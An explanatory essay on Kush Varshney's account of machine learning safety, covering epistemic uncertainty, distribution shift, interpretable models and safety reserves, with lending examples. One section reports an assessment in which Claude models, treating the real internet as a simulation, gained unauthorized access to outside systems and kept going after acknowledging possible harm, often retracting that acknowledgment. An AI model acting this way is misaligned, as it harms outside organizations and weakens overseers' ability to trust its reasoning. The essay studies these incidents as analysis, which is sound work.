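# Kush Varshney on uncertainty and distribution shift in machine learning safety

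## What does Varshney mean by safety, and which kind of uncertainty concerns him?

In machine learning, a program derives a rule for making predictions from examples instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. Lenders use such programs to judge loan applications and hospitals use them to help with diagnosis, so a wrong prediction can hurt someone. Kush R. Varshney, an electrical engineer at IBM Research, has argued since 2016 that the field needs a general definition of safety, and that engineering already has one. Under that definition, the builders of a system must reduce both the expected harm and their own ignorance of the conditions in which harm may occur. He holds that standard training deals only with the first of these.

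Varshney earned his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2010, has worked at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center since then, and has been an IBM Fellow since April 2024, according to his curriculum vitae (Varshney, 2026). He came to safety through work on predictions about people. He told ACM ByteCast (2023), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, that his first group at IBM used machine learning to predict which employees might resign, and also worked on health care. Questions of explanation and fairness were hard to avoid with such important decisions.

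Varshney makes the argument in three works. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) defined safety and applied the definition to the theory of machine learning. He then wrote a longer version with the engineer Homa Alemzadeh, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2017), which they first posted in October 2016. His book *Trustworthy Machine Learning* followed in 2022. He had drafted it for the publisher Manning as *Trust in Machine Learning*, and Manning's page lists early access from February 2021 and an estimated publication date of spring 2022. He ended up publishing it himself, as a free PDF and a paperback for about $6.85, because he wanted people anywhere to be able to get it.

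### From an outcome to a harm

Most definitions of safety belong to one trade. A safe toy has no lead paint, and a safe road curves no more than a set amount. Rules like these are no help with a new technology. For something more general Varshney went to Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, Swedish philosophers who study risk in engineering. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, had complained that the concept of safety was "under-theorised", since people so often defined it through the procedures of safety engineering. Varshney draws on a 2012 handbook chapter by Möller and on a 2008 article in which Möller and Hansson treat engineering safety as the reduction of both risk and uncertainty. (The 2008 article is also his source for four engineering strategies that he later carries over to machine learning.)

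The definition starts with an outcome, which a system produces from its internal state and inputs, and which people may or may not want. Each outcome has a cost, such as a level of illness, that Varshney says society can measure, "sometimes with difficulty". An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost passes some threshold. Below the threshold, it is a nuisance and outside the scope of safety. Risk is the expected cost of harm. Nobody knows which outcome will occur, but the builders know how likely each one is, so they can calculate the average.

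Let c(o) be the cost of an outcome o, p(o) its probability and t the threshold. An outcome is a harm when c(o) is greater than t, and the risk is the sum of p(o) × c(o) over all the harms. In an invented example, a program reads scans for cancer and the threshold is 10. A missed cancer has a cost of 100 and happens to 2 patients in 1,000. A needless second scan has a cost of 1 and happens to 50 in 1,000. The risk is 0.2 per patient, all from missed cancers. Second scans don't add to it, however common they are, because the cost of each is below the threshold.

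If the hospital buys a new scanner and nobody knows how often the program misses cancers on its images, the figure of 0.2 no longer applies, and the builders have no figure to replace it. Varshney calls this epistemic uncertainty. The probabilities are unknown, or only partly known, because people lack information that they could in principle obtain, though gathering it may be impractical. He defines safety as reducing or minimizing both risk and epistemic uncertainty, for harmful events only.

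He summarizes safety as reducing "the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected harms". An expected harm is one that the builders have foreseen and can give a probability, like the missed cancers on the old scanner. An unexpected harm comes from conditions whose probability they don't know. The phrase is slightly broader than his definition, since "unexpected" also suggests outcomes that nobody thought to list, while the definition covers only unknown probabilities. It also gives no way to weigh one reduction against the other. Varshney accepts that a builder may have to give up some measured accuracy to reduce epistemic uncertainty, and says that this increases safety, but how much accuracy to give up remains a matter of judgment.

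### Two coins

The uncertainty that remains in the scanner example even when every probability is known is called aleatoric uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) illustrates it with a coin flip. If the coin is fair, the chance of tails is one half, and further study won't improve the forecast. If the coin may be bent and nobody has tested it, the outcome is still random, but the forecaster also doesn't know the odds. A few hundred tosses would give a good estimate of the odds, though the result of each toss would still be random.

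Varshney is concerned with epistemic uncertainty because he thinks his field has neglected it. He writes that harmful outcomes often occur in conditions that are "rare, unexpected, or underdetermined". In a talk to the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, he said the main case is a training set that does not come from the true underlying distribution. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use.

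Manning's draft of the book keeps the same division. In its third chapter, *Safety*, Varshney describes safety as "minimizing two different types of uncertainty", and his headings pair aleatoric uncertainty with probability and epistemic uncertainty with possibility. The word "minimizing" needs some care when applied to aleatoric uncertainty, because studying a fair coin doesn't make it less random. A builder can lower the expected loss by staking less on the toss, but the toss remains just as random.

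"Possibility" also names a branch of mathematics. Possibility theory gives each outcome a degree between 0 and 1 for how well it fits what is known, and these degrees need not add up to 1. Heads and tails of an untested coin can both have possibility 1, since nothing rules out either. A forecaster restricted to probabilities would have to split a total of 1 between them, and an even split would be identical to the forecast for a coin known to be fair. In *Decoupling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties with possibility theory*, Hieu, Houssineau and colleagues (2025) observe that most researchers represent both kinds of uncertainty by probability, which causes trouble in applications that need to keep the two apart. They propose possibility theory for the epistemic kind.

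### Does the distinction hold?

Many decision theorists would reject the pairing. A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief, can handle the untested coin using only probability, by treating every bias as equally likely and averaging. The chance of tails is then one half, the same as for the fair coin.

Varshney knows of this objection but does not answer it or argue for the distinction. In 2016 he noted that some decision theorists think probability can capture all uncertainty, but said he would keep the distinction, "following" Möller. At the Carnegie Council he granted that a Bayesian might see no difference, but kept the distinction "for the purposes of this talk". Varshney (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming*, a set of slides from the same year as the book, repeats the 2016 wording and again cites Möller. His remark that harm often comes from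 rare and unexpected conditions is a good reason to pay attention to ignorance, but it leaves open whether ignorance needs its own mathematics.

Varshney could offer a better defence. Suppose that each tails injures someone, and toss each coin ten times. The chance of ten injuries in a row is 1 in 1,024 with the fair coin but 1 in 11 with the untested coin, because the same hidden bias governs every toss. A Bayesian can calculate both figures, so the objection still holds as a claim about what probability can express. But the average for a single toss is one half with either coin, so a builder who looks only at averages will miss a ninetyfold difference in the chance of disaster. The figure of 1 in 11 also assumes that every bias is equally likely, and someone who has never tossed the coin has no evidence for that. A rule that makes builders account for their ignorance separately is useful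 even if a perfect Bayesian could do without it.

Some critics of the distinction accept that ignorance matters but doubt that anyone can separate it from chance. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that even the roll of a fair die, the textbook case of pure chance, could be predicted exactly by someone who measured the die's starting position and every rotation. They therefore define aleatoric uncertainty relative to the data, as Var(Y|x), the variance that remains in the outcome Y once the recorded inputs x are known. All other uncertainty in a prediction is epistemic. Under this definition, uncertainty about the die is wholly aleatoric when no measurements are recorded, and the aleatoric part falls to zero when all of them are.

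This definition can conflict with Varshney's. Suppose a lender does not record whether applicants have just lost a job, and some applicants with identical files will repay while others will default. That variation is aleatoric under Gruber and colleagues' formula because it remains once the file is known, but epistemic under Varshney's wording because the lender could have asked about job loss. This matters for safety because a builder who attributes the variation to chance will stop looking for the missing information.

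Gruber and colleagues add that the two kinds may not separate numerically even in a very simple model. In linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, the width of the interval that should contain a new observation is proportional to √(1 + a). The 1 stands for noise in the outcome, and a for error in estimating the line, which shrinks as data accumulate. If a is 0.44, the relative width is 1.2, while noise alone would give 1 and estimation error alone about 0.66. These widths don't add up, but the variances under the root do, so this is a weaker point than the one about the die. A user who sees only the interval still cannot tell how much of it more data would remove.

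Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) go further in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They find existing discussions of the two ideas incoherent and attribute this to the use of two terms for more than two quantities. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025), a post on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, considers a learner that only has to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome for a single input. Even in this case, some published definitions put the learner's epistemic uncertainty at its maximum and others at its minimum.

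The distinction has nevertheless been useful in practice, and some of the evidence comes from its critics. Gruber and colleagues cite work on active learning, in which a builder with many unlabelled examples pays people to label only a few. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2022 that choosing examples with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing at random or by entropy, a common measure of overall uncertainty. Adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. This is what one would expect if the distinction reflects whether more information would improve the prediction for a given model and data set. Varshney's definition of safety needs little more than this. It still works if the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty moves when builders change the data they collect, although his phrase about knowledge obtainable "in principle" may lead readers to imagine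 a fixed boundary. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, also argue that discussions of risk from AI would gain from a clear analysis of uncertainty.

### Which applications count

The harm threshold excludes much of machine learning from questions of safety. In 2016 Varshney divided applications into two types. Type A covers consequential decisions about people, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. Type B covers low-stakes decisions made at large scale, such as how far a streaming service compresses its video, which story a web portal puts on top, and how a transcription program classifies sounds. He wrote that safety is paramount in Type A, while builders of Type B applications can concentrate on risk minimization, the reduction of average error.

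Varshney classified applications by the severity of their errors, then found that those with the more severe errors, Type A, also involve more uncertainty, though he saw no reason in advance why they should. A web portal can train on billions of data points, test alternatives on live visitors and measure its average performance over millions of clicks, so few cases go unexplored. A hospital often cannot be sure that its training records resemble its next patients, and it may use the model on only a handful of them. Varshney's book *Trustworthy Machine Learning* is also meant for people who work on Type A applications, as its AbeBooks description recommends it to practitioners "in high-stakes domains".

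Varshney and Alemzadeh later replaced the two types with three. They added cyber-physical systems, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, and renamed the consequential decisions "decision sciences" and the low-stakes applications "data products". In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, they judged that data products, such as advertising and spam filters, are not typically a safety matter. One reason Varshney gave at the Carnegie Council is that errors in data products usually only reduce the quality of service people receive.

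That exclusion is inconsistent with the definition, because the threshold applies to outcomes while the exclusion applies to whole applications, and one application can produce outcomes on both sides of the threshold. Varshney's example at the Carnegie Council was a spam filter that hides an urgent message from one's boss, which is far worse than losing an unimportant email. If the message came from a hospital trying to arrange an operation, the filter would have caused a harm in his sense. The 2016 definition also assigns costs to "sets of events" as well as to single ones. One badly chosen news story has almost no effect on a reader, but a million such choices, all leaning the same way, could together have a cost above the threshold. Both cases suggest that builders should look at what a product can do before they classify it as a matter of quality of service, though neither shows that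 most advertising is dangerous.

Consumer chatbots resemble Type B in how companies produce them. The training data are vast, huge numbers of people use them, and developers can compare versions on live traffic. But people often use them in Type A ways. The same person may ask for a film to watch and then whether two medicines are safe together. Even billions of ordinary conversations may include nobody with a particular patient's combination of drugs and illnesses, so the amount of data does not settle the question about medicines. In Varshney's 2016 examples, the severity of possible harm and the degree of ignorance varied with the type of product, but with a chatbot they can vary from one question to the next.

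By 2023 Varshney was treating chatbots as a safety problem. He told ACM ByteCast that generative models, which produce text, code or images, bring new risks that existing toolkits did not address. These include toxic language, invented facts and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. He cited chatbots that bully their users and systems that incite violence, and he wanted research to put such everyday harms ahead of long-term threats to human existence. His reason for excluding data products does not apply to a chatbot that bullies someone, because that person suffers more than a loss in quality of service.

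Generative models also make the definition harder to apply because it depends on identifying outcomes and their costs. A loan model can only approve or refuse, and someone can estimate the cost of each mistake beforehand, but a chatbot can produce any text. Varshney said in the interview that his group was still struggling to define hallucination, the usual name for invented facts, and no one can set a cost threshold for an undefined outcome. His definition also leaves society to measure the costs, but he complained that the safety limits of ChatGPT, Claude and Bard reflected what the engineers at each company thought was bad. He wanted the people affected to supply the principles instead, from sources as different as laws, corporate policies and indigenous knowledge.

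## Why does a low average error not make a model safe?

Most builders train a model by empirical risk minimization, which means searching for the model with the lowest average error on a set of past examples. Varshney objects that a model can do well by this measure even though its builders don't know under what conditions it will hurt someone.

Take a lender that wants to predict defaults. Each applicant has features X, such as income and occupation, and a label Y, which records whether the applicant went on to default. The model h turns the features into a prediction h(X), and a loss function L measures how far that prediction is from the truth. In the simplest version the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk of the model is its expected loss over all the applicants it could meet:

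R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

The lender can't calculate R(h), because it depends on a probability distribution that nobody can observe directly. What the lender has is a file of m past applicants. It can calculate the model's average loss on them, which is the empirical risk:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

With a loss of 0 or 1, the empirical risk is the share of past applicants that the model gets wrong. It indicates how the model will do on future applicants only if past and future applicants are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, Varshney notes, the empirical risk converges to the expected loss, R(h), as the number of examples grows. With few examples, the model that best fits the past data may still do badly on new applicants, so builders also limit how complex the model can be.

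R(h) is not necessarily the risk in Varshney's definition of safety. The two are equal only if the loss function measures human cost.

### What the average leaves out

In 2016, Varshney described three gaps between low empirical risk and safe use, and he and Alemzadeh repeated them a year later. One is that the training examples may not come from the same distribution as the data the model is used on. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* gives the example of surgical robots, whose training data often come from well-trained surgeons performing a few elementary tasks, such as simple suturing. These tasks may not represent what happens in a real operation. If builders know how the two distributions differ, they can correct for the difference, but sometimes they have no way to know this.

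Even when the training examples come from the right distribution, some cases are so rare that the data contain none of them. The model still gives an answer for these cases, but that answer depends entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions a learning method uses where its data leave the outcome open. Two models can agree on every past applicant and disagree about someone with ten times the usual income, and the data can't show which is right. Varshney and Alemzadeh mention a car in autopilot mode that failed to brake for a truck, in the first known fatality in over 130 million miles. The truck was unusually high and was white against a bright sky, a combination about which an average over 130 million miles gives almost no information.

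Finally, a deployed model handles a finite number of cases. R(h) is the average loss over an unlimited supply of cases, and the average loss on those that occur can be much higher.

Suppose a lender's model errs on 2% of common applications and 40% of rare ones, such as those from people with seasonal incomes. If 5% of applications are rare, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40%, or 3.9%. Then the lender advertises in a farming region, and half of its applications are now of the rare kind. The error rate rises to 21%, although neither the model nor its error rate on each kind of application has changed. The 3.9% figure was correct for the old mix of applicants, but it didn't show that the rare 5% produced about half of the errors.

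Bad luck can also raise the error without any change in the applicants. At an error rate of 3.9%, a branch that handles 20 independent applications will average fewer than one error but has about a 4% chance of three or more. After the change in the mix, that chance would be about 82%. A manager who sees three errors can't be sure whether the branch was unlucky or its applicants have changed. If the manager had thought such a change 5% likely beforehand, seeing three or more errors should raise that estimate to about 50%.

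Varshney classifies chance variation in a small sample as epistemic uncertainty. By his own definition it is aleatoric, since the 4% follows from a known error rate and knowing more about the distribution would not reduce it. It still matters for safety, because a builder who reports only the average error leaves it out. Varshney wrote in 2016 that if a hospital will use a model on only a handful of patients, the model's maximum error matters more than its average error.

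### Four kinds of distribution shift

Varshney returned to the mismatch between training and use in a 2019 article for XRDS, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. He called it the biggest problem in deploying machine learning, and wrote that models with superhuman results achieve them "only in the average case". He wrote that data set shift, as he then called it, can arise because the world changes after the builders collect their data, or because they can't get enough labelled examples of the world as it is now. He distinguished both from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false examples.

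The article lists four kinds of shift, with a one-line definition of each. The lending examples below are invented.

| Kind | What differs between training and use | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of features | A lender that served city workers starts to receive applications from farmers. |
| Prior probability shift | The distribution of labels | In a recession, 15% of borrowers default instead of 5%. |
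| Concept drift | The distribution of labels for given features | Interest rates rise, and people with the same income and occupation as earlier borrowers default more often. |
| Confounding shift | The distribution of labels for a given value of a variable that influences both features and labels | Region influences both occupation and repayment, and a drought raises defaults in one region. |

The definitions do not specify what stays the same, so one event can be several kinds of shift. For example, a recession that raises the overall share of defaults will probably also raise the share among people with identical files.

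Some kinds of distribution shift take a lender longer to notice than others. In the article's credit scoring example, the label is whether the applicant has defaulted three years later. If the new applicants are farmers, the lender can see that on the day they apply. But concept drift doesn't change how the applications look, so the lender may approve three years of loans before it has all the outcomes for the first ones. Its measured error stays low in the meantime because it can only measure error on old loans.

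*Distribution shift*, the ninth chapter of Manning's draft of the book, describes such shift in a heading as "a form of epistemic uncertainty". The chapter is set at Wavetel, a fictional Indian phone company that has expanded into several African countries and offers credit there through mobile money. If Wavetel used records of borrowers in one country to judge applicants in another, it would not know how often the new applicants default. Its uncertainty would be epistemic because it could find out by lending to some of them and waiting.

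The shift is a difference between two populations, and the epistemic uncertainty is the company's ignorance of that difference. Measuring how the two countries differ removes Wavetel's ignorance but not the shift. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco. If its engineers plan to use it in Boston and allow for the weather, the shift is relatively easy to manage, but shifts that nobody anticipated cause trouble.

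### Unknown unknowns

CSET calls these unanticipated situations "unknown unknowns". The phrase would suit Varshney's argument, but he does not use it himself in the two safety papers, the Carnegie Council talk or the 2019 article. It appears in the 2016 paper only in the reference list, in the title of a work by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost on challenging people to find a model's "unknown unknowns". Varshney's own phrase is "the possibility of unexpected harms", so any definition of "unknown unknowns" attributed to him would be a reconstruction.

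Other researchers use "unknown unknowns" in a different sense from CSET's. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues apply it to cases in which a model is highly confident and wrong. They call cases in which the model errs with low confidence known unknowns. They trace unknown unknowns mainly to a mismatch between the training data and the cases the model meets in use. An error can be an unknown unknown in this sense even when the situation was foreseen. For example, a lender may fully expect applications from farmers and still have a model that is confidently wrong about them.

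Varshney cites Attenberg and colleagues when discussing the model's confidence. Many classifiers are least confident near the decision boundary, the line that separates predicted repayers from predicted defaulters, and more confident further away. He accepts this pattern where examples are plentiful. But an applicant unlike anyone in the data may lie far from the boundary and receive a confident prediction, even though inductive bias alone may have set the boundary there. That is close to what Lakkaraju and colleagues mean. His "unexpected harms" are closer to CSET's meaning, because they depend on what the builders know.

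### Who will resign from IBM?

In Varshney's best worked example, he and his colleagues used personnel and pay records to predict who would leave IBM voluntarily in the next six months. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* describes three sources of epistemic uncertainty in the project.

The team treated employees who had resigned as positive examples and current employees as negative ones. Some of the negative labels were wrong because those employees were about to resign. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 current employees will leave within six months. A model that reproduced all 1,000 labels would have zero empirical risk on them but would miss all 40 employees who will leave.

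The data also contained a pattern that was real but temporary. IBM had acquired companies whose employees' contracts required them to stay for a fixed period. A few features connected with those contracts predicted resignation well in the historical data but would not in future. Testing the model on other records from the same years would not have exposed the problem, because those records contain the same pattern. The team found it because they had insisted on a model whose rules people could read.

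One employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion. If the data contain nobody else like that, the model's prediction depends entirely on its inductive bias. The team sent such cases to a person.

The study gives concrete examples of the gaps, and the contract pattern is good evidence that a predictive feature can be useless for the task. The study is weaker evidence about harm because Varshney and Alemzadeh do not report how many predictions each problem affected or what happened to the employees. The intended response to a prediction was also something like a pay rise, so a wrong prediction might cost the company money or leave an employee without a rise, which is mild compared with a missed cancer.

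### When the objective is wrong

All three gaps concern what builders don't know about the cases their model will be used on. A critic can reply that many failures have a different cause. For example, a model may do harm because its builders chose the wrong objective, even if they had plenty of data from exactly the right distribution.

Varshney points out that a standard loss function compares only the predicted and true labels, so it gives the same loss to every error of the same type, no matter whom it harms. He also observes that the right loss depends on whose interests count. A loan applicant wants approval even if their file suggests they won't repay. The lender wants to approve only applicants who are likely to repay, and the usual loss function matches this view. Society wants the system to treat protected groups fairly.

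He encountered the conflict in a project on solar panel loans for the rural poor in India. One available feature was the applicant's surname, which in that area strongly indicates religion and caste. Including it improved accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the system less fair. More data would not have solved this problem, because the surname did help to predict the label, and a lender that knew the whole distribution would have had the same reason to use it.

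In 2016 Varshney wrote that risk minimization "captures the risk component of safety" and misses the uncertainty. But training minimizes the average of the chosen loss, and if that loss ignores harm to people, a lower R(h) can come with higher expected harm. The same paper lists loss functions among the things that risk minimization fails to capture, so he saw the problem, but he did not conclude that standard training can then fail on risk as well as on epistemic uncertainty.

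The 2019 article offers one way to treat problems with objectives as problems with data. Varshney writes that if the present world systematically disadvantages some people, builders should want training data that capture "what could be" rather than data that reflect that world. Prejudice in the data then looks like another mismatch between the training distribution and the desired one. The comparison is limited, because nobody can collect a sample from a world that does not exist. Someone has to decide what that world should be like, however much data is collected.

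At the Carnegie Council, Varshney described choosing the loss function as "eliciting the values of society". His definition of epistemic uncertainty concerns unknown probabilities and takes the harm of each outcome as given, though one could also call a builder's ignorance of those values epistemic. Ignorance doesn't explain why a company would leave a harm out of the loss function when it knows its product causes that harm to other people.

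In *Scopes of Alignment* (2025), Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues criticise leading developers for aligning their language models to a single set of values, meant for every context and for all time. Alignment means trying to give a model the behaviour and values that people want from it. The paper proposes three ways to be more specific about this. Competence is the knowledge, skills or behaviour the model should acquire. Transience is whether a requirement holds everywhere, like a duty not to steal, or only in some settings, like a company's rule that staff need a manager's approval before they book flights. Audience is whom the model serves, from one person to everyone. The main example is an imagined counselling system that would need to behave differently in the United States and China.

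The paper extends Varshney's earlier work with the idea that an objective can suit one setting and be wrong in another. If a developer moved the American counselling system to China and somehow supplied perfect data about its new users, its predictions might be accurate and its advice still unwelcome. Varshney and colleagues do not test the proposal in an experiment. They also leave open how to choose the right scope, though they suggest narrowing it until few conflicts of value remain. That could work for two countries with different customs, but it would not settle the disagreement over the solar loans between the applicant, the lender and the rest of society, which concerns the same decision in the same village.

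### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

Ignorance and a wrong objective can be hard to tell apart in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Varshney's safety papers are years older than the incidents, so applying his framework to them extends his view and is not his own analysis.

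Part of the case looks like distribution shift. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that its models may therefore tend to conclude that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. That conclusion was right in training but wrong on the real internet. The tests before release did not reveal the problem because they had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted limits, so the builders had no examples from what Varshney would call the region that mattered.

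Missing information does not explain everything, though. Anthropic took the evidence that the model Claude Mythos 5 had received during its incident and showed it piece by piece to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs of reality added. At one decision point, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. When told unambiguously that the target was live, the model did not continue by the same route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

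Investigators also interrupted the replayed incident with questions. Sometimes the model's answers acknowledged a possibility of real harm, such as a 10% chance. When investigators then asked why it was continuing, it stopped or scaled back in only 7% of these cases and retracted the acknowledgment in 56%. A 10% chance of serious harm is a large risk under Varshney's formula, so a system that gave enough weight to harm would stop without waiting for certainty. The fault, which Anthropic calls recklessness, seems to lie in objectives that gave too much weight to completing the task relative to harm to outsiders.

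Ignorance better explains another of the incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

In both incidents, Anthropic's staff did not know how their models would behave under these conditions, though they could have tested it. This was epistemic uncertainty in Varshney's sense, even if what they didn't know about was a faulty objective. His framework can therefore describe the staff's lack of knowledge without identifying what went wrong in the model.

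Anthropic did not find a single root cause. It did train another version of Mythos 5 with more of the exercises meant to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where the model was rewarded only if it accepted failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version had a median of 2, compared with 4 for the released model. The extra exercises changed both the training situations and the rewarded behaviour, so either could explain the improvement.

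## What does he recommend when the conditions of use are unknown?

Varshney first recommends finding out what the conditions of use are. In the XRDS article he writes that the best remedy for distribution shift is to train on data that match those conditions, though he admits that good labelled data are hard to get. According to the article, builders who can't get such data can adapt the model to the new distribution if they know what it looks like. Otherwise, they should look for a model that performs tolerably across several distributions. The book's chapter *Distribution shift* makes the same division, with separate parts on adaptation and robustness.

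### Adapting to a known shift

One way to adapt is to give some training examples more weight than others. Let p_train(x) be the share of applicants with features x in a lender's old files, and p_use(x) their share among the applicants it is about to meet. Each old file then gets the weight

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

As the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024) sets out, the weighted average loss over the old distribution equals the plain average loss over the new one:

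E_use[L(h(X), Y)] = E_train[w(X) × L(h(X), Y)]

In the lender example, the share of rare applications, such as those from people with seasonal incomes, rose from 5% to 50%. Each rare application in the old files therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10, and each common one gets about 0.53. With these weights, the lender could have estimated the new error rate of 21% from its old files before the new applicants arrived. It could also have retrained the model to do better on seasonal incomes. The estimate would be rougher, though, because 50 of every 1,000 past applicants would carry half the total weight. A weighted average over 1,000 applicants would be about as noisy as a plain average over 190.

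The equation holds only under covariate shift, where people with the same features default at the same rate in both populations. If interest rates have risen and everyone defaults more often, the old labels understate the risk of default however they are weighted. Weighting also cannot help with a kind of applicant who never appears in the old files.

The article also mentions generating artificial examples from the desired distribution, and discarding examples by setting their weight to zero. Many defences against data poisoning discard anomalous examples. That could reduce safety, because an honest but unusual applicant also looks anomalous, and the data may contain only one such applicant.

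All these methods need some knowledge of the new distribution, and a lender entering a new country may have none. Speakman addresses this case in *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring*, a talk from IBM Research Africa. The lender has no repayment records from the new market and doesn't know the distribution of borrowers' features there, so it can't calculate p_use(x).

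### Four strategies from engineering

For conditions that builders can't describe in advance, Varshney borrows the four strategies that Möller and Hansson found across engineering. Inherently safe design removes the hazard, such as by filling an airship with helium instead of hydrogen. A safety reserve makes something stronger than its expected load requires, as with a hurricane-resistant window. Safe fail means a system remains safe when it stops working. For example, a dead man's switch halts a train if the driver lets go. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the device itself, such as audits, training and posted warnings.

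These measures appeal to Varshney because they don't depend on exact probabilities. Helium, for example, is safe however often sparks occur. The window maker, though, still has to decide how strong a wind to plan for.

### Removing misleading patterns

In machine learning, the counterpart of hydrogen is a pattern that predicts well in the training data for a reason that won't last, like the contract terms in IBM's resignation data. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* proposes keeping such patterns out by using models that people can read and by excluding features that don't cause the outcome.

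Varshney's 2022 slides show how short a readable model can be. His IBM colleagues won a competition held by the credit-scoring company FICO with a rule for home-equity loans. An applicant with at least 23 satisfactory accounts needs a risk score of at least 70 and can be using at most 63% of their revolving credit. An applicant with fewer accounts needs a score of at least 76 and can be using at most 78%. A loan officer can check this in a minute and might ask why people with fewer accounts may use more of their credit.

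Varshney doesn't accept explanations fitted afterwards to a complex model as a substitute, because the complex model still makes the predictions. He adds in the XRDS article that the explanation and the prediction disagree most often where the model lacks robustness.

Critics of readable models usually object that they are less accurate. Varshney and Alemzadeh conceded in 2017 that this might be true on standard measures, but thought the loss worth accepting. In 2019 Varshney wrote that readable models tend to be just as accurate if the features describe the task well. In the 2022 slides, he argues that the trade-off disappears when a person makes the final decision using information the machine lacks. If the machine gives only a yes or a no, the person loses information that a more detailed output would have kept. But he acknowledges that the theory doesn't distinguish a readable rule from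 a black box that reports probabilities, so it is a weak argument for readable rules in particular.

In *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022), which Varshney co-wrote, a decision tree with eight leaves (end points) had a balanced accuracy of 70.9% on US mortgage applications. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on approved and on denied applications. A more elaborate model, which adds up a separate score for each feature, reached 72.3%. Using an extremely simple model therefore lowered balanced accuracy by 1.4 points here, but people can inspect both models, so we can't draw conclusions about black boxes from this comparison. Mortgage files also have named columns such as income and debt. Varshney's condition about good features is much harder to meet with a photograph of a mole, which has only pixels.

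Finding causal features is harder still. One approach is to collect data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and keep only relations that hold in all of them. Invariant risk minimization searches for a representation of the data from which one and the same predictor is the best in every environment. Its common practical version minimizes

Σₑ [ℓₑ(θ) + γ × ‖∇_w ℓₑ(w·θ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

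Here θ is the model, ℓₑ is its loss in environment e, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if no slight rescaling of the model's output would lower the loss in any environment.

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, again including Varshney, tested seven variants of this method in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023). One test was to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in a data set of coloured images. Colour matches the right group 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, so a model can do well by using colour and ignoring shape. Earlier researchers had trained on all 50,000 examples at once. When Zhang and colleagues used small batches instead, average accuracy across the variants rose from 67.02% to 68.44%. The weakest variant rose from 65.39% to 68.37%, level with the rest, so much of the earlier ranking had reflected the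 batch size.

They also found that testing in a single new environment can give a false sense of invariance, and they cite earlier work in which these methods did worse than ordinary training. A more basic difficulty is that a relation that holds in two hospitals may fail in a third, so the method can only be as good as the variety of environments that builders supply. Distribution shift has remained a problem since the arrival of large language models. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2025), still calls it a persistent "Achilles' heel" of machine learning.

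### Leaving a reserve

A mechanical engineer can express a reserve as a ratio between the load a part can bear and the load it was designed for, or as the difference between them. Varshney and Alemzadeh use both forms. Let θ stand for the unknown condition, such as next year's mix of applicants. R(h,θ) is the risk of model h under that condition, and R*(θ) is the lowest risk attainable by a builder who knew θ. The builder chooses h to limit or minimize one of these:

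max over θ of R(h,θ) / R*(θ)

max over θ of [R(h,θ) − R*(θ)]

The analogy is loose because a large ratio is good in a bridge but bad here. The comparison with R*(θ) is included because some conditions are hard for any model, and a builder shouldn't reject a model for unavoidable errors.

In this invented example, a lender doesn't know whether its mix of applicants will change.

| | Risk, old mix | Risk, new mix | Largest ratio | Largest difference |
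|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 21% | 2.1 | 11 points |
| Model B | 8% | 12% | 2.0 | 4 points |
| Best attainable | 4% | 10% | | |

Model B does better on both measures, though only slightly on the ratio. Choosing it gives the lender some protection if the mix changes, but if the mix stays the same, B will make twice as many errors as A, or four more per hundred applicants. A lender who could estimate the probability of the change would choose A whenever that probability was below about 31%, because A's expected error would be lower.

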